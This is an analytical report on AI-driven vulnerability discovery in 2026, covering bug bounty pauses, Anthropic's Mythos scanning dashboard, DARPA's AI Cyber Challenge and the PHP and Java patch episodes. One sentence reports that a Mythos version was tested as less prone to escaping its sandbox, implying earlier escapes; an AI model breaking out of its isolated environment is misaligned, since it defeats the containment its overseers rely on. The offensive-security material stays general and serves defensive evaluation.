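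Unpaid reports more than doubled, so money cannot have been the main cause of the volume in 2026. It is harder to tell whether ending payments improved the quality, because AI models improved over the same months. Google provides a partial comparison. It was still paying in October, when it complained that the vast majority of automated submissions to its open-source program were invalid. That fits the view that rewards attract bad reports. But in March Google had warned about low-impact problems as well as invented ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). If it counts harmless bugs as invalid, its reports may resemble curl's more than the complaint suggests.

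The curl team has been happiest with a closer relationship, like the one it has with the security company Aisle. Aisle's engineers spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had found. Stenberg credits the skilled people behind the findings, and in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) he notes that Aisle's staff also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. A bounty attracts many more people looking for bugs, but it gives them little reason to stay and help with repairs.

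Since October 26, 2026, the team has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below that level, and Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he concedes that the policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, but he sees no way to avoid this.

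### Other programs that paused in 2026

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, first tried to filter the people who sent reports. After a surge of poor submissions over the winter, its team required a minimum reputation score on HackerOne. In February it stopped newcomers without a score from submitting there and told them to contact its security staff another way, as Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* explains. A filter like this saves time, but it also makes it harder for a newcomer to report a serious vulnerability.

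The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne runs for open-source projects, stopped taking submissions on March 27. Software companies had paid into it, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne (2026) said that AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them. On October 1, Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products, although it still accepts reports about the supply chain behind them. It plans to redesign the program and expects to give an update in early 2027.

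Google closed its program because it received too many invalid reports, while HackerOne closed the fund because it received more valid ones than it could handle. Both paid people to find flaws, which AI has made cheap. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products and has an interest in the comparison, and better tools could shorten the checking. But a program that pays only for finding flaws is now paying for the cheapest part of the work. Google has suggested that participants turn to its other bounties or to a separate program that rewards patches.

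### A bounty to settle a doubt

In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for discovering the origin of the seeds, numbers the NSA had supplied to generate a set of mathematical curves. NIST published the curves in 2000, and much of the internet's encryption relies on them. The NSA had not said where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce secretly weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known explanation, which was that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had derived the seeds from a joke about deserving a raise and then forgotten the wording.

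In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda promised $12,288, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. A team at Anthropic claimed the prize in October 2026, after an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. The team donated the $36,864 to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that provides free security certificates for websites.

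Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the procedure. The most detailed theory of sabotage required the NSA to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculated that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable results, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices (roughly a billion), about a trillion times too few. Nobody has yet found a good reason why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the procedure produces.

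Most specialists already trusted the curves, so the answer did not require anyone to change their software. Valsorda wanted to restore public confidence, and *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), written for the nonprofit that received the money, also argues that the doubt had been eroding trust. The winners gave the prize away, so its value may have mattered less than the attention it kept on the question.

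This bounty avoided the usual difficulties. The engineers who funded it did not own the curves, but nobody needed permission to study the seeds because they were public. One of the funders was on the winning team, but this matters less because anyone with the right software could check the answer, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion.

### Weaknesses that nobody owns

Weaknesses in a supply chain seldom suit a bounty this well. Suppose a hospital's two suppliers of a medicine both get the main ingredient from one factory, much as the invented town's two phone companies relied on one cable. A bounty could reward someone for discovering this, but nobody would own the problem or set the legal scope of the search, and it wouldn't be obvious who should pay.

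The hospital would suffer if the factory closed, but it can't order its suppliers to find another source. It also can't authorize a searcher to enter their computers or inspect their contracts. If it paid for the discovery, every other hospital that used the medicine would benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Companies that relied on the same open-source programs paid for rewards through a common fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, which gave 80 percent of each reward to the finder and 20 percent to the project that made the repair. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* shows how fragile this arrangement was. Node.js is a volunteer project with no budget for rewards, so its payments stopped when the fund paused. It has invited companies that depend on it to sponsor a new bounty, but any sponsor would again be paying for protection that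 its competitors get for free.

The fund also paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed a flaw, fixed it and published a notice. This kept it from rewarding false reports or building up a list of unfixed flaws. Under the same rule, someone who found the problem with the shared factory might never be paid, because no single company has to fix it. Dropping the rule would reward the discovery but could create a dangerous list of problems that nobody is responsible for fixing.

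Disputes would also be harder to settle. Software has an international system, CVE, for numbering and publishing vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that if a project refuses to list a genuine flaw, the finder can appeal and someone else can list it. This gives finders some protection, but it also makes maintainers spend time on flaws they consider trivial. Hospitals and drug companies would need a similar way to decide whether a shared supplier is a serious weakness or just a normal way to save money.

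A health regulator might supply several of the missing pieces. It could use a levy on the industry to pay rewards for evidence from public records, so nobody would need permission to test anything. If it had the legal power to demand contracts, it could check the claims. But public records may not reveal the factory, and employees who know about it may owe their employers confidentiality. The regulator would also need the power to require a second source, or enough money to pay for one.

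## AI-assisted discovery: Anthropic's Mythos scan of open-source software

Bug bounty records show how many flaws people reported, but not how many they missed. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, avoided this problem by planting flaws in real programs and counting how many of those flaws AI systems could find.

### A contest with a known number of flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a system that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a detailed study of the contest, that the organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones instead of reusing those, because language models might have read about the old flaws during training. To get credit for a discovery, a system had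 to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A working repair earned more points than a discovery, and systems that submitted many wrong answers lost points.

DARPA (2024) published the semifinal counts. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final counts and the percentages for both rounds.

| Result | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
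|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The 86 percent is the combined recall of all seven finalists. A flaw counted as found if at least one system found it, so a company that used only one of the systems should expect a lower figure. DARPA originally announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made recall 77 percent, and later corrected the total to 63.

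Zhang and colleagues also tried to find the planted flaws by ordinary fuzzing, which needs no language model. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing found more than half of the flaws (34 of 63), including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organizers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test how well the systems could repair them. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers attribute largely to the language models.

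Breakdowns also affected the results. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the systems. Another ran out of memory and produced only proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, scored nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up, and the study attributes this mostly to its system continuing to work. Many of the people who wrote the study are also at Georgia Tech, but this explanation gives the winner's search technique less credit than the scores alone would suggest.

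On average, the teams spent about $152 per task and took 45 minutes to submit a repair. A task usually meant examining a whole program or a recent change to one, and some tasks contained no planted flaw, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. The figure presumably excludes the cost of building the systems.

Recall can't be calculated from the 18 real flaws, because nobody knows how many others were in the 54 million lines of code the systems examined. By then AI had also found flaws outside competitions. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

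### Who could use Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organizations that build, maintain or protect important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024.

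Anthropic withheld the model from general release because attackers could use it to find flaws as easily as defenders could. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) recounts the company's argument that a broad release would probably lead to widespread exploitation. The restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare, and the software developer Willison (2026) agreed with it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic wrote in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon, so the restriction could protect software only temporarily.

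Anthropic has since widened access. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). It later let customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, benefit from the newer Mythos 5 without direct access to the model (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the version released in November is better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of its isolated environment.

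### From candidate to fix

Anthropic itself also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. If the maintainers agree that the problem matters, they write and release a fix.

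Anthropic sends some reports directly to maintainers instead of through the outside firms, sometimes because the maintainers have asked to see everything at once.

Anthropic publishes running totals on a public dashboard. The November 2 figures come from Anthropic (2026) and cover other Claude models as well as Mythos. The May figures for reporting and patching come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer who copied them from the dashboard the day after it appeared. The other May figures come from a surviving copy of that month's dashboard.

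| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
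| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, only 1,862 came through the outside firms' review, which is 31 percent of the 6,009 flaws judged real. The other 3,225 bypassed the firms, and some may be false alarms, so the table does not show that Anthropic reported 85 percent (5,087 out of 6,009) of the flaws judged real. The patched total of 629 also combines both kinds of report, so dividing it by 5,087 does not show how often maintainers fix a flaw that an outside firm has confirmed.

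The other 4,147 findings that the firms judged real include many flaws that Anthropic says it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity, and others that someone else had already reported.

Between May and November, the number of reports roughly tripled and the number of patches rose more than sixfold, so patches went from 6 to 12 percent of all reports. Some of this improvement came from the passage of time, since many of the reports counted in May were only a few weeks old.

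The backlog of candidates that no firm had reviewed also grew over those 164 days, from 21,119 to 31,590. The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day, while the models added about 91. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else. Some of these candidates have gone straight to maintainers, who have to check them instead.

### Anthropic's explanation of the gap

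In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers have to fix a flaw before its details become public. Some projects had probably released fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic had missed them. Its reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

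By October the company was mainly emphasizing its own shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic responded with the free scanning service that curl joined, which sends reports to maintainers without human review. Its *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

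Sending unverified reports directly to maintainers gets the reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to check them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 such reports by October 8. The dashboard's figure for November 2 was only 3,225, because Anthropic had since found that many of the reports duplicated its other findings and had stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. Maintainers who received the duplicates had to recognize that two reports described the same flaw, which a human reviewer could have done before the reports were sent.

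A much smaller project suggests that more checking can help. The German technology site KIberblick runs an AI-assisted search of open-source software and checks every finding before reporting it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The site has an interest in making its method look good, and the 15 projects may not be typical of the 680 that Anthropic contacted. Maintainers can also deal with an average of eight reports per project more easily than with a long queue, however good the reports are.

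### What the partners found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic before Mythos existed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and submitting it, the model produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then told the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each one first. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148.

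Mozilla's engineers found that a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the problem and a proposed patch were especially useful in deciding whether to trust a report. Mozilla could accept unchecked reports because it has paid staff to sort them. A volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings might not be able to accept them.

With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. This is the program's strongest public result because Mozilla, which owns the software, confirmed the flaws and fixed them.

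Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, used Mythos on its most important systems. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team considered Mythos's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives neither rate, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was. Anthropic also says that after a month, the partners together had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Those flaws are separate from the open-source findings on the dashboard, and outsiders have no comparable record to check them against.

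In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 public high- and critical-severity CVE records from notable organizations in June 2026, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The increase fits the partners' accounts, but it does not show how many of the flaws Mythos found, because other AI tools were improving and companies had new reasons to search their own code.

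### Critics of the program

In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not describe in detail. He found "something fishy about the data" and was puzzled that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of a flaw until it is fixed, because a description would help attackers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking most of the findings.

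Schneier also said that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He offered no comparison, and making one would require the unpublished data he complained about. The two Firefox searches suggest that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6, but they were not a controlled test. Differences in the amount of searching, the people involved and the browser version may all have contributed to the gap.

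Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, began tracking the program by listing CVE records that credit Anthropic. VulnCheck found 40 in April, 28 of them in Firefox. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 as of November 9, or about 0.5 percent of all CVE records published that year. Only two of those flaws were known to have been exploited in real attacks.

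One record in 200 is far less than a reader might expect after hearing only that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. But the count is incomplete. It includes only flaws credited to Anthropic, so it misses much of what partners find and fix in their own products. Organizations also fill in the credit field differently, as VulnCheck itself pointed out in April. Some maintainers fix a flaw without requesting a CVE record, and others have not yet published one. The share also gives a trivial flaw in an obscure program the same weight as a critical flaw in a browser.

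The low number of attacks is even harder to interpret. VulnCheck presents it as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, which may be true of many of them. The number could also be low because defenders found and fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them. Telling these explanations apart would require checking how often attackers exploit flaws of similar severity, in similar software, that Anthropic did not find.

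VulnCheck also says that only 217 flaws have been fixed, while the dashboard lists 629. KIberblick found that both numbers come from Anthropic. The 629 figure counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. The 217 figure counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which keeps the details of most findings hidden until their disclosure deadlines. The larger figure is the better estimate of patches released, but having two such different totals makes the program needlessly hard to follow. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement for its own products.

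Poireault asked Anthropic to comment on VulnCheck's audit but had received no answer when his article appeared.

### What a 94 percent true-positive rate means

The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they checked to be real, whereas curl's maintainers had earlier received many reports of flaws that didn't exist.

But the firms have looked at only about 17 percent of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to findings that seem critical or highly severe, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590.

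VulnCheck thought it odd that the rate had risen from 90.8 percent while Anthropic was marking more findings as duplicates or withdrawing them. The definition of a true positive explains much of this. A duplicate counts because the flaw is real, even if someone reported it earlier. A flaw that the maintainers don't intend to fix also counts, perhaps because attackers can hardly ever reach the code. The rate therefore measures whether the firms believed the finding, and a project could learn very little from a batch of reports that were 94 percent true positives.

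Anthropic calls the true-positive count only one indicator of the program's impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. It also warns that a firm may have misjudged a finding in either direction.

The rate is a poor measure of severity. In May, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical and reviewers had since checked.

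| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28% |
| Not real | 165 | 9% |

Reviewers confirmed nine out of ten of the flaws they checked, but agreed with Mythos's severity rating in only six out of ten cases. A maintainer who handled the reports in the order Mythos suggested would spend much of the time on flaws that could have waited. Anthropic used these results to estimate that its scan had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. The estimate assumes that the thousands of unchecked findings were as likely to be correct as the ones reviewers had chosen to check first.

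Maintainers tend to rate the findings as even less severe. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained in June that Anthropic did not publish the scoring behind any of the ratings, so outsiders could not see where the model and the humans had disagreed. Maintainers know how people use their program and which parts attackers can reach, and the code a model reads may not show this. Some maintainers may also have a motive to play down flaws in their own work.

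KIberblick recounts that in May curl's maintainers spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings and found one low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck cites curl's later experience with the scanning service as evidence against the 94 percent figure, but the outside firms had not checked those reports, so they cannot contradict it. The reports are better evidence of what maintainers receive when nobody checks the findings first.

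Some of the findings were serious. One flaw, in an encryption library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it. A true-positive rate doesn't measure how much harm this prevented, which depends on whether a criminal would have found the flaw, how many devices were exposed, and how many have installed the patch.

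The rate also doesn't measure recall. DARPA could calculate recall because it had planted the flaws, but Anthropic scanned programs in which nobody knows how many flaws exist. Anthropic points to CyberGym, an academic test on which language models went from finding under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. CyberGym measures recall on flaws that people had already discovered. Those are probably easier to find than the ones people have missed, so the scores may overstate how well the models find unknown flaws. When Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox flaws, Ben Asher and colleagues also worried that it might have seen some of them in training, so they then searched the current version for new ones.

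The two Firefox searches allow a rough estimate of how much the first one missed. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mythos then found another 271. If all 271 were already in the browser during the first search, that search found 22 of at least 293, or no more than 8 percent. The estimate is loose because Mozilla may have introduced some of the 271 between the searches, and the first search covered only part of the code. But the first search had looked very successful at the time. It found 14 high-severity flaws, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

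Nobody can yet make the same calculation for Mythos, because it requires complete lists from two separate searches of the same version of the software. Only a few overlaps with other teams' findings are known. Garrity found ledger entries where the patch was older than Anthropic's report, and the security company Aisle had found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, well before Anthropic reported it.

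## Repair after discovery: the software patches of 2026

A software patch protects a computer only once someone installs it there. By early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and each patch then had to reach every computer that ran the software.

### From a report to a repaired computer

The maintainer first confirms the flaw and writes a fix that does not break other programs. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slowest repairs.

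Other suppliers then have to pass the fix on. A hospital may buy a scheduling system that contains its own copy of Java, the software that runs programs written in the Java language. When Java's owner releases a fix, the hospital may have to wait for the scheduling company to include it in the next version of the system. The hospital may not know that the system contains Java.

Finally, the user's technical staff test the update, choose a time to restart the system, and install it. Testing matters because a bad update can stop a system as completely as an attacker could. Many companies take weeks or months to finish these steps, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026).

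But waiting has become more dangerous. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. Google reported in November that attackers now use language models to do this (cited in Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

### More than 100,000 records by mid-November

By November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records published that year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had counted only 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025, so by its figures the pace rose from about 132 records a day to about 308.

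Trackers use the same public list, but they may update at different times or treat withdrawn records differently. They can also assign a record to different years, since an organization may reserve a number in December and publish the details in January. These two trackers' counts differ by less than 3 percent, which hardly affects the comparison with 2025.

Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the company fixed 622 flaws in July, a record at the time. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) puts September's total at nearly 1,000. October's total alone exceeded the 1,261 flaws Microsoft fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. The October 2025 release fixed about 170.

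Even the vulnerabilities fixed in a single release are hard to count. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) give totals that differ by two. Such totals can vary depending on whether they include flaws in other companies' components or flaws that Microsoft had already fixed in its online services.

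Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in these totals to people using AI to search for flaws. A CVE record appears when someone publishes a flaw, which may be long after a programmer introduced it, so the increase does not mean that software got worse in 2026.

### How PHP's developers repaired two old flaws

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that both flaws had been in the software for more than a decade.

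One of the flaws first came up in 2024, when outside specialists spent two months auditing PHP. A limited budget had confined the audit to the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Finding the flaw did not lead to a repair, and work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) draws on the foundation's later account to explain the delay. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree. Few developers knew that part of the code well enough to help, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

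AI changed the developers' view of how serious the flaw was. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws, with evidence that attackers could exploit them. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that Calif found them through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP security staff made the repair their top priority and released it 71 days after Calif's report.

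They had planned a coordinated disclosure, in which the public would learn of the flaws only when the fix was ready to install. Companies that distribute PHP received the fix early so that their customers could update at once. But in the last few days, rumors spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, so the foundation brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. According to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix early that morning, before PHP's own release was ready, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

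Someone else may have known about the flaws earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17 but could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

On release day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed. With an up-to-date inventory, they would have had the answers in minutes.

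PHP's developers repaired only the versions they still support, so many systems had no fix to install. The security service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15 percent, reported a version too old to receive updates. Cisco's security researchers suggested that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. Neither figure is a count of confirmed vulnerable systems.

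Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the feared wave of website break-ins had largely not happened. Three weeks later, PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them remained from October because the first fix was incomplete. Operators who had interrupted their services to install that fix had to interrupt them again.

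The foundation has since announced dozens of internal changes. It says its leaders would now learn much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix is stuck on difficult trade-offs. This change addresses the 2024 delay, which lasted far longer than the 71 days of repair work in 2026.

### One hour to find a flaw in Java

Calif's next major discovery, a serious flaw in Java, cost little to find. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a Calif researcher found it in about an hour, using an OpenAI coding tool and less than $200 of computing. Calif published its findings on November 17, the same day that Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix. The fix was part of an update that covered 652 flaws across Oracle's products, so customers had to pick out the urgent one.

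Calif and Oracle disagreed about how urgent the flaw was. Calif scored it 9.2 out of 10, and *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) gives Oracle's score as 8.1. Scores of 9 and above count as critical, so a company that repairs critical flaws first would have prioritized this one under Calif's score but not under Oracle's.

CISA told organizations to look for affected copies of Java, including those inside other companies' products. Calif says that 90 percent of the Fortune 500 run OpenJDK, the free edition of Java in which it found the flaw. An attacker could not necessarily break into all of them, because only certain versions of OpenJDK have the flaw, and whether an attack works also depends on the hardware and on how each program uses Java. Calif withheld the details of attacks on particular products to give users time to update. Nobody had reported a real attack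 when Otto's article appeared.

### What caused the November outages?

While companies were installing these patches, several large organizations had serious technical failures within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected their explanations.

| Organization | Date in November 2026 | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 or 12 (reports differ) | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
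| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | Communications, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Customers' payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | 17 | The App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | 17 | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled routine maintenance |

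The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system became public later in the month, but it was a separate incident.

The evidence for a link to security patches is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had left some systems, including some at the NSA, unable to restart properly. The agency's explanation is consistent with his, since maintenance normally includes installing patches. But the NSA has not published an account of the failure.

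The evidence about the banks is more indirect. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the banking outages to badly installed patches. The Washington Sun cited three unnamed people who said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats the Sun's report but notes that her publication had not verified it. JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug. A bank might also prefer to blame a large number of AI-found flaws rather than its own careless testing, so a detailed technical account would be better evidence than a private explanation to politicians.

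Microsoft's network fix is an even weaker example. The company began installing it months before the outage and has not said what it was for, so it may have had nothing to do with security. Microsoft said AI agents did not cause the outage. The public explanations for the aviation agency and Apple do not identify a security patch.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin went much further, saying he believed "super intelligence" was behind the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). None of the affected organizations has supported this belief.

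Large systems also failed after faulty updates before AI could find many flaws, as in the CrowdStrike incident of 2024. Researchers would need to compare the number of outages with earlier years and identify which ones followed security updates to show that hurried patching has made outages more common. A cluster of outages at well-known organizations in one week is not enough evidence. Still, it is plausible that hurried patching causes outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Forlini that technical staff had so many fixes to install that they could not always test each one fully.

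### Has all this discovery made software more dangerous?

One reading of 2026 is that software flaws have been found faster than they have been fixed, leaving the public more exposed. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a company that takes three months to install a patch would be too late for more than half of the flaws that attackers use.

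The drop from 120 to 80 days may be partly due to the method. If VulnCheck grouped flaws by publication date, the 2026 group would leave out those that attackers had not yet used, which would make the median look shorter. CrowdStrike, whose figures do not depend on that comparison, found that when a working demonstration of an attack was public, 88 percent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

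The more hopeful reading is that attackers are not making full use of the new discoveries. If they were, the share of flaws known to be exploited should have risen, but VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4 percent, roughly the same as before. Only one of the more than 1,400 flaws in Microsoft's October release was already under attack when the fix came out.

But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4 percent, the 2025 records would include about 670 exploited flaws, and VulnCheck had already listed 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November. The 2026 number will probably grow, because many of this year's records are only weeks old and attacks on those flaws may still come. It also includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

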